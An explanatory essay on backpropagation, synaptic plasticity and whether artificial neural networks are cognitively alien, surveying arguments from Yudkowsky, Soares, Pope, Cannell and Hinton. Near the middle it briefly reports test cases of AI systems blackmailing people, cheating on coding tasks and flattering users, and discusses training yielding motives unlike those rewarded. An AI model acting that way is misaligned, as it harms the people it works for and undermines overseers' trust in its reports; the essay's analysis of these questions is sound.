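# Backpropagation, learning in the brain, and whether artificial neural networks are alien minds

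## How artificial networks and brains learn

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are neural networks trained with an algorithm called backpropagation. Brains also learn largely by changing the strength of connections, the synapses between nerve cells. But a synapse is a physical junction that only the signals reaching it can change, and the brain almost certainly does not run backpropagation in the form that computers do. Some people infer that trained networks must be alien minds. Others reply that the brain probably does something close to backpropagation anyway. Both arguments depend on the idea of a learning rule, the procedure that determines how each connection strength changes with experience.

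### Units, weights and layers

A unit in an artificial neural network receives numbers from other units, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce one number, its activity. Real neurons send brief electrical pulses, or spikes, so researchers usually treat a unit's activity as a stand-in for a neuron's firing rate.

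Most networks have their units arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the pixels of an image, and the output layer holds the answer. The layers between them are called "hidden" because the task does not specify what their activity should be. Some tasks are impossible without hidden layers, such as deciding whether a row of six on/off values is mirror-symmetric. No single value is evidence for or against symmetry, so adding up evidence from the individual inputs cannot give the answer. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the paper that made backpropagation famous, describes a network trained to solve this problem with two hidden units.

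A network's architecture is its pattern of units and connections, which is fixed before learning starts. It rules out most possible wirings. In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) calculate that just eight units can be wired in 2⁶⁴ ways, or more than 18 quintillion, if each connection is either present or absent. An architecture also favours some solutions over others that would fit the data equally well, a preference called an inductive bias. In a convolutional network, groups of units must respond to the same feature at every position in an image, so a network that can detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. This suits vision, where objects can appear anywhere, but would be a poor fit for smell.

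Once the architecture is chosen, the weights still have to be set. ResNet-50, a popular image network, has over 23 million of these adjustable numbers. To set them, developers choose an objective, a quantity that learning should reduce or increase. This might be a reward or the gap between the network's output and the right answer (the error, or loss).

Training also determines the network's representations, the patterns of activity by which it encodes its inputs. In one of the clearest examples, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a five-layer network on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship (Colin, aunt), the network had to produce the right relatives. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked anyone's nationality or generation. After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 facts, the hidden units encoded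 features that nobody had built in. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. The network also gave the right answers for the four facts left out of training.

### Credit assignment

When a network with 23 million weights gives a wrong output, the credit assignment problem is to work out which weights should change and by how much. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, compares this to working out which moves lost a game of chess. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) gives a biological example in which a child misnames a letter. The fault may lie in synapses in visual areas, speech areas, the associative areas between them, or all three.

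One crude way to assign credit is to nudge one weight at random, run the network again, keep the change if the error fell, and go on to the next weight. This works, but very slowly. *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019) puts the advantage of backpropagation over random nudging at a factor equal to the number of connections, or 23 million for a network with 23 million connections.

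Backpropagation is fast because it calculates the effects of all those nudges without making them. The result is the gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the error would change if each weight were slightly higher. Training then lowers each weight a little if its number is positive, raises it a little if the number is negative, and repeats the process. People often picture the error as a landscape in which each location is a setting of the weights, the height is the error, and the gradient is the slope. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that moving downhill may not lead to the lowest valley, but they found that their networks very rarely got stuck anywhere much worse.

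### Backpropagation on two weights

The smallest useful example is a chain with one input x, one hidden unit h and one output y:

h = w1 · x

y = w2 · h

Let x = 1, w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2. The forward pass computes the activities h = 0.5 and then y = 1. With a target of 0 and the loss function ½y², the loss is 0.5.

The backward pass starts from the output. The slope of ½y² is y itself, so the loss rises at a rate of 1 as the output rises. The output is w2 times h, so the effect of w2 on the loss is that 1 multiplied by h. To reach w1, the calculation has to go back through the hidden unit. A rise in h raises the output w2 times as fast, and a rise in w1 raises h at the rate x. Multiplying along the chain gives:

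gradient for w2 = y · h = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

gradient for w1 = y · w2 · x = 1 × 2 × 1 = 2.0

Raising w1 from 0.5 to 0.51 confirms this, because the loss rises from 0.5 to 0.5202, or about 2 units of loss per unit of weight. A learning step then subtracts a tenth of each gradient from its weight. This changes w1 to 0.3 and w2 to 1.95, so the output drops from 1 to 0.585 and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.17.

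The gradient for w1 contains w2, a strength stored at a different connection. If w2 and the target are both changed to −2, and the loss is now half the squared gap between output and target, the output is −1, which is too high by 1, as before. The input and the hidden activity, on either side of the first connection, are also unchanged. But because w2 is different, the gradient for w1 is now −2.0, so w1 should go up, whereas before it should have gone down. A computer has w2 in memory and can look it up, but it is hard to see how a synapse could.

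### The general formula

In a larger network each unit feeds many others, so the backward pass has to add up all the routes by which a unit affects the output. Write aᵢ for the activity of unit i, zᵢ for its weighted input, f for the function that turns zᵢ into aᵢ, and wⱼᵢ for the weight from unit i to unit j in the next layer. Each unit gets an error term δ, which measures how fast the loss would rise if the unit's weighted input rose. For an output unit with target t and a squared-error loss, it is the gap (a − t) times f′(z), the slope of f at that point. For a hidden unit it is:

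δᵢ = f′(zᵢ) · Σⱼ wⱼᵢ δⱼ

and the gradient for each weight is then a product of two numbers:

gradient for wⱼᵢ = δⱼ · aᵢ

For a whole layer l, the same formula is δₗ = f′(zₗ) ⊙ (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁), where Wₗ₊₁ is the table of weights leading into the next layer. The raised T means the weights are used in reverse, from outputs to inputs, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. In the two-weight chain, f leaves its input unchanged, so f′ is 1. The error terms are 1 for the output and 2 for the hidden unit, and multiplying them by h and x respectively gives the two gradients above.

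So each weight's change depends on the activity of the unit it comes from and the error term of the unit it leads to. The activity is available at the connection, but the error term is harder to obtain because it depends on weights and errors downstream, all the way to the output.

The method also extends to networks with loops, in which activity feeds back over time. Rumelhart and colleagues treated each time step as another layer, a variant later called backpropagation through time. It requires storing the whole history of activity for the backward pass. Architectures have changed a great deal since 1986, but training has changed much less. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) survey the main families of network in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* and conclude that the largest demonstrated systems still depend on backpropagation or close relatives of it.

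### How synapses change

Neuroscience started from a simpler idea, proposed by the psychologist Donald Hebb in 1949, that when one cell repeatedly helps fire another, some growth or metabolic change makes it better at doing so. *Non-Hebbian spike-timing-dependent plasticity in cerebellar circuits* credits the neurobiologist Carla Shatz with the popular version, that neurons that fire together wire together. In 1973 Bliss and Lømo discovered long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in a synapse's strength through use, which was a key prediction of Hebb's.

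In its simplest mathematical form, Hebbian plasticity changes a weight in proportion to the product of the activities of the sending (presynaptic) and receiving (postsynaptic) neurons. *Spike-Based Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Space* defines it more generally as a weight change that depends only on the states of those two neurons and possibly on the weight's current value.

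The plain Hebbian rule increases the error in the two-weight chain. All the activities are positive, so both weights go up. With steps a tenth the size of the activity products, w1 becomes 0.55, w2 becomes 2.05, and the output rises from 1 to about 1.13, further from the target of 0, which the rule doesn't use. Hebbian rules can pick up correlations in their inputs, and they explain some kinds of learning, but they are poor at correcting mistakes deep inside a network. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn*, the Stanford neuroscientist Daniel Yamins describes Hebb's rule as a narrow and insensitive way of using error information.

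Later experiments showed that the order and precise timing of the spikes matter at many synapses. According to *Presynaptic Spike Timing-Dependent Long-Term Depression in the Mouse Hippocampus*, a synapse strengthens when the receiving neuron fires within 10 to 15 milliseconds after the sending one, and weakens when the order is reversed. Researchers have found this spike-timing-dependent plasticity in every species they have studied, from insects to humans. *Calcium and Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity* traces the classic pattern in the hippocampus and neocortex to experiments by Markram and colleagues, Bi and Poo, and Debanne and colleagues, among others.

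The pattern is not universal, and "spike-timing plasticity" refers to a family of rules. *Astrocytes gate Hebbian synaptic plasticity in the striatum* reports experiments on brain slices from young rats in which the receiving cell was made to fire shortly before the input arrived, 100 times at one pairing a second. This order weakens a typical cortical synapse, but in one cell, with a gap of 12 milliseconds, the synaptic current had more than quadrupled an hour later. Whittington and Bogacz describe another form, in which nearly simultaneous spikes strengthen the synapse regardless of which comes first.

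All of these rules work over milliseconds, but reaching for a cup takes a second or more, and the reward may come even later. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) reviews an idea for how synapses could learn despite this delay. Joint activity of the two neurons sets a temporary flag at the synapse, called an eligibility trace, and the weight changes only if a further signal of reward, punishment, surprise or novelty arrives before the flag fades. The obvious candidates for that signal are neuromodulators, chemicals that influence many synapses at once. The best known is dopamine, which is released by neurons that encode a reward prediction error, roughly the reward received minus the reward expected.

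Unlike Hebb's rule, a broadcast of this kind signals success and failure, but it cannot specify what each synapse contributed to the error. In the two versions of the chain, the output was too high by the same amount, yet w1 needed opposite changes. A network can still learn from a broadcast alone, by trial and error across many attempts, but Whittington and Bogacz report that this is slow and scales badly to larger networks.

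Not every known synapse fits the scheme of joint activity plus a later signal. *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* models a form of learning in the hippocampus in which the trace depends only on the sending neuron, because experiments there contradict rules that require both neurons to be active together. Neuroscientists know a good deal about how particular synapses change, but they have not found a general learning rule for the brain, and there may not be a single one.

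### What makes a rule local

A learning rule is local if it uses only signals physically available at the synapse being changed. These include the activity of the two neurons the synapse connects and the synapse's current strength. Dopamine counts, even though it comes from far away, because it reaches the synapse. The signals must also be available when the change happens, so a rule that uses what happened three seconds ago is local only if the synapse has kept some trace of it.

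Hebbian and spike-timing rules pass this test, but backpropagation as written fails it because the change to w1 requires the value of w2. Only the error term causes this failure. If some circuit in the brain delivered the right δ to each neuron, the remaining step (multiplying δ by the incoming activity) would be as local as Hebb's rule. Most attempts to find a brain-like version of backpropagation propose such a circuit, or something that would work nearly as well.

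In their 1986 paper, Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that parallel hardware could easily implement gradient descent by "local computations", but also that their procedure, in its current form, was "not a plausible model of learning in brains". These claims seem contradictory, but the explanation may be that hardware can have wires that carry error terms backwards using the same weights, while brains may not have anything equivalent.

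### Four things that shape a trained system

The learning rule is only one of the things that determine how a trained system turns out. Doerig and colleagues distinguish it from the architecture, the objective and the data, and *Beyond the reducing valve*, a more recent paper on modelling altered states of consciousness, uses the same four-way split. Here is how it looks for a typical language model and for a human brain:

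| | Language model | Human brain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | Layers of units that engineers designed | Anatomy that evolution and development produced |
| Objective | Predict the next piece of text; later, often, earn high ratings for answers | No agreed answer; predicting the senses and gaining reward are two candidates |
| Data | Huge collections of text, often with images | A lifetime of sensation and action in one body |
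| Learning rule | Backpropagation with gradient descent | Several kinds of synaptic change, only partly understood |

The rows of the table can be varied separately, at least in a computer. An engineer can train one architecture on the same data and objective with two different learning rules, or use backpropagation to train both a text predictor and a robot controller. Doerig and colleagues note that data, objectives and learning rules all strongly affect a network's behaviour and internal states. A language model differs from a person in every row, so we can't attribute a difference between their minds to any one row from that comparison alone.

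Artificial networks and brains also differ in when they learn. Backpropagation normally changes a language model's weights only during training. Once deployed, the model answers questions using forward passes alone, with no target, loss or backward pass, so its weights are the same after a conversation as before. It can still use a name that the user mentioned ten minutes earlier, because the earlier text is part of its input. Developers retrain models and release new versions, and some experimental systems update their weights while in use. Brains, by contrast, have no separate training phase, since their synapses keep changing as they perceive, think and act.

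## What alien could mean, and the argument from the learning rule

A mind could be alien in its material, its history or its cognition. A language model, for example, runs on silicon and gained its abilities through backpropagation. The cognitive sense matters most here. A system is cognitively alien if its concepts, ways of reasoning or motives differ from those of human minds. An unusual material or history does not by itself make a system cognitively alien, but it may be evidence that the system is.

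### Levels at which two minds can differ

Two minds can differ in any of these respects:

- Material: what the system consists of, such as neurons or computer chips.
- Learning rule: how experience changes its connections.
- Learned algorithm: the steps it goes through, once trained, to solve a problem.
- Representations: how it encodes its inputs.
- Behaviour: what it does in each situation.
- Motives: what it is trying to bring about.

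Two minds can differ at one level without differing at another. Suppose two people both answer 62 when asked for 27 + 35. One adds the units, carries the ten and adds the tens. The other moves 3 from the 35 to the 27 to make 30 + 32. Their behaviour is the same but their algorithms differ, even if they sat in the same classroom and learned through the same kinds of synaptic change. Their goals may differ too, if one is trying to pass an exam and the other wants to please a parent.

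The learned algorithm is different from the learning rule, though the two are easy to confuse. When a language model answers a question, it runs the procedure its weights implement, which no engineer chose directly.

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a well-known division of this kind in his book *Vision* (1982). The computational level covers what a system works out and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations it uses and the steps it takes, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Learned algorithms and representations belong to the algorithmic level, and material belongs to the implementational level. Behaviour and motives fit the computational level only roughly, because Marr was thinking about tasks such as seeing depth, not about what a creature wants.

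The learning rule has no obvious place in this scheme, since Marr's levels describe a system at work and a learning rule describes how the system came to work that way. But we can analyse learning at the same three levels. At the computational level, a network reduces its error by gradient descent, which means moving downhill on the error. At the algorithmic level, backpropagation is one way of finding out which direction is downhill. At the implementational level, the calculation could run on a chip or, conceivably, in living tissue.

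Gradient descent doesn't require backpropagation. In the two-weight chain, nudging w1 from 0.5 to 0.51 gave nearly the same slope as the backward pass. An engineer could train a large network this way, nudging each weight slightly to measure its slope, then adjusting all the weights together. This would be extremely slow, but the weights would end up almost exactly where backpropagation would have put them. Two learning rules can therefore follow completely different steps and produce nearly the same trained network. One commenter on *Brains and backprop* (2018), a LessWrong post about how soon human-level AI might arrive, drew the natural conclusion that we should ask whether the brain uses gradient descent, however it finds the gradient.

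Philosophers have a similar idea about material, called multiple realizability: different physical systems can perform the same mental function. Hilary Putnam, who made the idea famous in the 1960s, used pain as an example. An octopus and a person have very different nervous systems, but it seems possible for both to be in pain, so pain can't be identical to one particular state of a human brain. If Putnam was right, being made of silicon is not enough to make a mind alien, though it doesn't follow that any given machine has a mind, or has one like ours. Whether two systems share a mental function also depends on how finely we describe it. An octopus and a person may share pain if pain is whatever makes an animal protect an injury, but probably not if it includes everything a person thinks about the injury.

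### The argument from the learning rule

The argument that backpropagation makes artificial networks alien usually appears in fragments. In full, it needs four premises:

1. Artificial neural networks learn by backpropagation.
2. Brains do not learn by backpropagation or by anything equivalent to it.
3. Systems with different learning rules acquire different cognition.
4. The difference is large enough to call alien.

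The first premise is true of nearly all the leading systems. The premise about brains contains two claims. *Neural Networks*, an online course book on machine learning, states both that brains do not train by backpropagation and that there is no evidence that they use global error signals or gradient descent over a fixed architecture. The claim about backpropagation is almost certainly right if it means the algorithm as written. The claim about global error signals is too strong, because dopamine broadcasts reward prediction errors, which is a kind of global error signal.

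The claim that the brain does nothing equivalent to backpropagation is also ambiguous. A brain that never performed backpropagation's steps might still make nearly the same weight changes, or it might make different changes and end up with much the same abilities. Anyone who makes the claim needs to say which of these they are ruling out.

The argument depends mostly on the step from different rules to different cognition. This step uses a fact about how a system learned to draw a conclusion about its concepts, reasoning and motives, which are at other levels. The slow nudging method shows that the inference has exceptions. It could still hold as a tendency, if rules that differ as much as backpropagation and synaptic plasticity usually lead to different solutions. That would be an empirical claim about networks and brains, and describing the two rules isn't enough to establish it. Even a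 reliable difference might be small. People differ from one another in how they reason and what they want, so the last premise requires a standard for how much difference counts as alien.

### The mirror argument

People who think that artificial and human minds are alike sometimes reason in the opposite direction:

1. Artificial neural networks learn by backpropagation.
2. Brains learn by local rules that approximate backpropagation.
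3. Systems with similar learning rules acquire similar cognition.
4. So artificial and human minds are alike.

Discussion of this argument tends to focus on whether the brain approximates backpropagation. But even if the match were perfect, we could infer nothing about the minds without assuming that similar learning rules produce similar cognition. That assumption doesn't follow from the one in the argument for alienness, that different rules produce different cognition. Different recipes might always make different cakes, and the same recipe could still make different cakes when the ingredients changed.

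Backpropagation can produce a text predictor or a robot controller, so one learning rule can lead to different cognition. Another commenter on *Brains and backprop* argued that even if we knew children did backpropagation whenever they heard a sentence, we would know little about how their grammatical knowledge works, because backpropagation can train so many different things. The same commenter mentioned capsule networks, which Geoffrey Hinton designed to represent three-dimensional objects in a way he thought closer to the brain's than a convolutional network's. Capsule and convolutional networks both learn by backpropagation, so any difference in their representations would have to come from the architecture.

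The mirror argument became popular after a mathematical result about predictive coding, a model in which each layer predicts another's activity and learns from the local mismatch. *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop Along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* reported that this kind of learning can approximate backpropagation in a very wide range of networks. The LessWrong writer lsusr concluded that it "permanently fuses artificial intelligence and neuroscience into a single mathematical field" and that it could lead to new brain-like hardware. The blogger Scott Alexander (2021), who quotes these claims in *Unifying Predictive Coding With Backpropagation*, replied that the two fields remain very different in practice, and warned that he knew almost nothing about the mathematics. He took the research as some evidence that artificial and natural intelligence are more similar than people had thought.

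Alexander's cautious version is reasonable, but the support for it is indirect. The result concerns what a model can calculate and doesn't establish that brains implement that model. If they do, brains and artificial networks have similar learning rules, which makes one suggested source of difference less likely, but their architectures, objectives and data differ as much as before.

### Does Yudkowsky's case depend on the learning rule?

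The best-known advocate of the view that AI will be alien is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, quotes a podcast in which Yudkowsky pictured all possible minds as a giant sphere with humanity in one tiny corner. He compared humans to cars of the same make and model in slightly different colours. This claim is about how many designs are possible and doesn't depend on how any of them learns.

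Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares developed the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a mature AI's preferences will be complicated, practically impossible to predict and very unlikely to match ours, however engineers train it. Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that the book uses an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who ate energy-rich food and had children, and the result was a species that likes ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect training to produce a mind that wants something other than what it was rewarded for.

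The book does discuss gradient descent, mostly to explain how little engineers know. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, in the book's online supplement, says that engineers understand the process that grows an AI but not the numbers that process produces. Soares made the link to alienness in an interview with Persuasion, where he suggested that because people grow AIs, we should think of them as more like "a strange alien organism" than a traditional computer program.

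None of this depends on brains learning differently from artificial networks. In the evolution analogy, humans are the example of minds whose motives diverged from what evolution selected for. If engineers replaced backpropagation with a perfectly brain-like local rule, they would still be training a system whose workings they couldn't read and selecting it by its outward results. In the podcast that Pope quotes, Yudkowsky did ask whether gradient descent could do the job at all, but his complaint was that optimising for one thing on the outside gives you something different on the inside, which would apply equally to a local rule.

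The learning rule matters more to some of his critics. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that evolution is the wrong comparison. Evolution can only adjust the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network, and human learning also directly changes the connections that determine behaviour. They therefore expect a much closer relationship between training and motives than the evolution analogy suggests. For example, they argue that a child raised in a culture that universally condemns lending money at interest will very probably come to condemn it too.

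This reply depends on learning changing individual connections, not on how it finds the changes. A crude local rule and exact backpropagation both change individual connections, so the reply would work equally well if the brain did nothing like backpropagation. The example of the child is weaker, because a child already has inborn drives. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a theory by the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes that divides the brain into two interacting systems. One learns from experience, while the other is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals, priorities and reward signals that shape the learning. If Byrnes is right, two creatures could have identical learning rules and upbringings and still want different things.

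Buckman defends the comparison with evolution in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. He points out that, under a few assumptions, the expected change in an evolving trait follows the gradient of fitness, so backpropagation is a far more efficient way to compute the update that natural selection makes. He also gives a reason to doubt the analogy. Large language models already have more parameters than human DNA could account for, and they start a session far more capable than a newborn baby. The comparisons with evolution and with brain learning are compatible, because gradient descent can resemble evolution in the direction it moves and brain learning in what it changes.

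Both sides' evidence is mostly about behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI systems blackmailing people in tests, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users, which they see as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all three behaviours are distinctly human. They have a point, but a system that learned from human writing could misbehave in human-looking ways for reasons unlike ours. Neither side's reading of these cases depends on whether synapses approximate backpropagation.

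### The view that data matters more

Pope, an AI alignment researcher, thinks Yudkowsky's sphere of possible minds is misleading. Real-world data with many dimensions tends to cluster in thin strands separated by vast gaps, and he expects the minds that people could soon build to cluster the same way. He argues that few learning processes can produce a powerful mind, and that evolution and engineers have converged on similar ones, which combine a large amount of prediction with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning. He holds that human values do not form by principles very different from those of deep learning.

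The similarity that Pope describes between brains and networks is mainly in their objectives. Both could learn to predict their inputs and gain reward while using quite different rules for changing their connections, and Pope does not claim that the rules match. He says that data will cause more of the differences between minds than details such as the architecture or optimiser, because learning processes are much simpler than the data they run on. In his view, near-future AIs will be more like us than their learning process alone would make them, because they learn mostly from human text.

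Pope's evidence is narrower than his conclusion. He cites one paper in which researchers joined parts of networks from separate training runs, and another in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 parameters, although the network had nearly 30 million. Both results suggest that similar training set-ups lead to similar networks. But they compare artificial networks with each other, so they don't show how far any of those networks is from a brain. Pope also lists optimisation algorithms inspired by biological neurons among the approaches that researchers have tried and that mostly don't work very well. That suggests the choice of rule can affect how well a network learns, whether or not it changes the network's concepts.

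Jacob Cannell, who founded the computing company Vast, made the bolder claim in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) that all significant mental algorithms are learned. According to this universal learning hypothesis, a brain starts with its learning and reward machinery, a rough architecture and a small library of simple circuits. The rival view, evolved modularity, is that the mind contains many specialised programs that evolution built for tasks such as recognising faces and avoiding predators.

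Cannell's most striking evidence is a 2000 experiment in which Sharma and colleagues redirected nerve pathways from ferrets' eyes into the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That region developed the edge-detecting features typical of visual cortex and came to support vision, although less well than normal visual cortex. He also cites blind people who use "visual" parts of the brain to navigate by echoes.

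These cases show how much the input matters when the learning rule stays the same, but not what would happen if the rule changed. For that, Cannell relies on a different finding, that a wide variety of learning algorithms can reproduce the features and connectivity of the cortex when trained on suitable sensory data. He concludes that data is "all that matters" in the end, which is his essay's most direct challenge to the premise that different rules produce different cognition. But features such as edge detectors are very different from reasoning and motives. Many methods may discover edges because edges are common in images.

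A commenter objected that brain regions specialise in similar ways across people, and that many mammals can perform complex behaviours at birth. Cannell answered that simpler brains rely more on innate circuits, while animals with larger brains and longer lives have more to gain from learning. He also accepted that backpropagation is not biologically plausible, and suggested that the brain might use a related method called target propagation. His hypothesis does not need the brain's learning rule to match backpropagation exactly, because in his view what a network learns depends mostly on its data.

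Cannell later made a more specific argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). He compares training a language model to distillation, in which engineers train one network to reproduce the outputs of another. People wrote most of the text on the internet, so a model that learns to predict it is partly learning to emulate human minds. He says this explains why language models showed human-like biases and were susceptible to flattery. This argument doesn't depend on the learning rule, since any rule that learned to predict the text would be enough.

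One commenter replied that a system can reproduce human errors without the kind of thinking that caused them. Another compared language models to realistic painted statues, and noted that some rare strings of text made the models behave bizarrely, in ways no person would. Distillation trains a network to match outputs, or behaviour. It may also produce human-like representations and algorithms if those are the easiest way to predict human writing, but researchers would have to examine the network's internals to confirm this.

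### Learning rules and ability

Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of the 1986 backpropagation paper, spent years looking for ways that a brain might do something close to backpropagation. *Brains and backprop* summarises a talk in which he answered the standard biological objections. But in interviews after he left Google in 2023, he said that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. He pointed out that language models stored far more facts than any one person knew, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain.

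This argument is about ability, and a better learner is not necessarily an alien one. The comparison is also uneven, because the models were trained on far more data. Cannell estimates that GPT-3 trained on about 50 human lifetimes' worth, and that GPT-4 may have trained on 1,000. Each learning rule could be better for its own situation. A brain has a huge number of synapses and relatively little experience, so it may need a rule that gets the most from each example, whereas a language model has to fit a great deal of data into fewer connections.

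*Brains and backprop* starts from the same possibility, that brains don't use backpropagation, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In 2018, people still outperformed AI at a wide variety of tasks and often needed far fewer examples. *Brains and backprop* argues that if evolution could have given us backpropagation but gave us something else, there was probably a remarkable algorithm that AI researchers hadn't found, and human-level AI was a long way off. If the brain does use backpropagation, researchers and evolution had found the same solution, and the remaining work was mostly engineering. If evolution could never have produced backpropagation, just as it has never given an animal wheels, its absence from the brain would tell us little.

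The reasoning depends on the assumptions that evolution would have found the best learning rule available to it and that the learning rule is the main thing limiting AI. AI has advanced enormously since 2018 even though no one has settled whether the brain uses backpropagation, so the question looks less decisive for forecasting than it did then.

### An octopus, two rules and a copied network

At least some of an octopus's synapses strengthen with use, much as ours do. Researchers have found this strengthening, called long-term potentiation, in its vertical lobe, a brain area involved in learning and memory. Yet few people expect an octopus to think like a person. Its last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago, most of its roughly 500 million neurons are in its arms, and it usually lives alone and dies within a few years.

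If an octopus does have a very different mind, then similar synaptic learning is not enough to make minds alike, which weakens the mirror argument. A defender could reply that nobody knows the octopus's full learning rule, and that it may differ from ours in some crucial way. That is true, but nobody knows the full human rule either, and the mirror argument depends on a claim about what the human rule approximates.

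In the opposite case, two different rules train one architecture to do exactly the same thing. Suppose the two-weight chain starts with w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2, so its output equals its input, and has to learn to output half its input. With small steps, backpropagation changes both weights and settles at about w1 = 0.256 and w2 = 1.953. A simpler, local rule changes only w2, using the output error and the hidden unit's activity, and settles at w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 1. The weights multiply to 0.5 in both networks, so the outputs match for every input.

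The networks differ slightly inside. Given an input of 1, the hidden unit's activity is 0.256 in the network trained by backpropagation and 0.5 in the other. This is only a difference of scale, and it would be odd to call it a different way of thinking. Larger networks could differ more substantially, because their hidden units could encode different features and combine them in different steps, like the two people adding 27 and 35. So if "cognition" means behaviour, these two small networks refute the claim that different learning rules always produce different cognition. If it means representations or learned algorithms, researchers have to look inside the networks to find out whether their cognition differs.

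Matching on every input is also a demanding condition. Two image classifiers that both score 95% on a test may fail on different pictures and may respond differently to pictures unlike any in the test. Someone who believes the learning rule matters could reasonably say that two rules will rarely lead to the same function in practice.

Finally, suppose an engineer copies a trained network's weights onto a new computer, as companies routinely do to run many copies of one network. The copy has never been trained, but it responds to each input just as the original does. If the original has concepts and motives, it is hard to see why the copy would lack them. This suggests that a learning rule affects how a network thinks only through the weights it produces.

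The copied weights came from a network that did learn by backpropagation, so the learning rule can still be evidence about what they contain. Some philosophers would go further and say that history matters in itself. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby, destroying his body and, by coincidence, turning the tree into his exact physical duplicate. He held that the duplicate would act just as he did but could not recognise his friends or mean anything by its words, because it had no history of contact with people and things. He did not suggest that thought also depends on which algorithm adjusted the connections during such a history.

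A person's synapses keep changing. A copy of someone's brain with the same synapses but a different learning rule would at first think as that person does. It might slowly come to think differently, because each new experience would change it differently from how it would change the person.

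## Why the brain cannot run backpropagation as written

Neuroscientists began arguing that brains could not use backpropagation almost as soon as the algorithm became famous. Researchers usually trace the weight transport problem to Grossberg's *Competitive Learning* (1987), which compared backpropagation with several rival models, including his own. The best-known critic was Francis Crick, who had moved into neuroscience after co-discovering the structure of DNA. In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), he complained that most of the new networks were unrealistic in important respects. Quanta Magazine quotes his conclusion that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation".

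Three decades later, in *Backpropagation and the brain*, Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues (2020) largely accepted that the cortex could not meet the algorithm's strict requirements, and asked whether it might estimate gradients by other means. This answers objections about details of the algorithm better than objections about things that any gradient-based learner would need.

### The weight transport problem

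As the two-weight chain showed, backpropagation multiplies each error by the forward weights on its way back. Synapses in the cortex mostly pass signals one way, so the error would need a separate return path whose strength always matched that of the forward connection. In the chain, one learning step took w2 from 2 to 1.95, so the return connection would have had to drop to 1.95 as well.

The cortex has many feedback connections, but they don't seem to mirror the forward ones. Hinton's slides for *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, a talk he first gave in 2007, list three "obvious reasons" why the brain cannot be doing backpropagation. One is that neurons lack point-by-point return connections with the same weight in both directions. Daniel Yamins told Quanta Magazine that a neuron may have access to its own synaptic weights but not to another neuron's.

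Some information about synapses does travel backwards. Newswise (1997) described an experiment on a network of three neurons from the hippocampus, in which the effect of weakening a neuron's output synapse spread back to its input synapse. The researchers suggested that this might be part of a biological version of backpropagation. But the algorithm needs a positive or negative error multiplied by the strength of the output synapse, not just a change that spreads backwards.

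This mismatch rules out the exact algorithm. It is weaker evidence against looser versions, because artificial networks can learn even when errors are sent back through fixed random weights, although they do worse on hard problems.

### Separate passes and stored activity

A computer keeps every unit's activity in memory between the forward and backward passes, because each weight's gradient is an error term multiplied by one of those activities. In the chain, the gradient for w2 was 1 × 0.5. If a new input had raised the hidden unit's activity to 0.9 before the error came back, a synapse using the current activity would have calculated 1 × 0.9, combining the error from one event with the activity from another.

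Brains don't pause between events, and nobody has found a clock that switches the whole cortex between forward and backward passes. *Biologically Plausible or Implausible*, a set of 2019 lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, lists the need for such a clock among eight ways backpropagation is implausible.

The problem is probably manageable when the delay is short. If an error returns within a fraction of a second, a synapse only needs a brief record of its recent activity, which is roughly what an eligibility trace is. Some models avoid separate passes by letting forward signals and errors flow at the same time.

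### Errors that stay separate from activity

Another of Hinton's three reasons was that it is hard to see how a neuron could signal to other neurons both how active it is and how its activity should change. Each hidden unit needs its own error term, which can be positive or negative. But a neuron's firing rate can't go below zero, and the neuron generally sends the same spikes to all its targets.

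Errors in backpropagation also affect the network's activity only by changing its weights, whereas feedback in the cortex affects activity directly. Pieter Roelfsema of the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience found that when monkeys fix their gaze on an object, the neurons representing it become more active. He attributes this to feedback, and told Quanta Magazine that the feedback is "not an error signal". If errors arrived through such feedback, they would disturb the activity that the synapses need to store.

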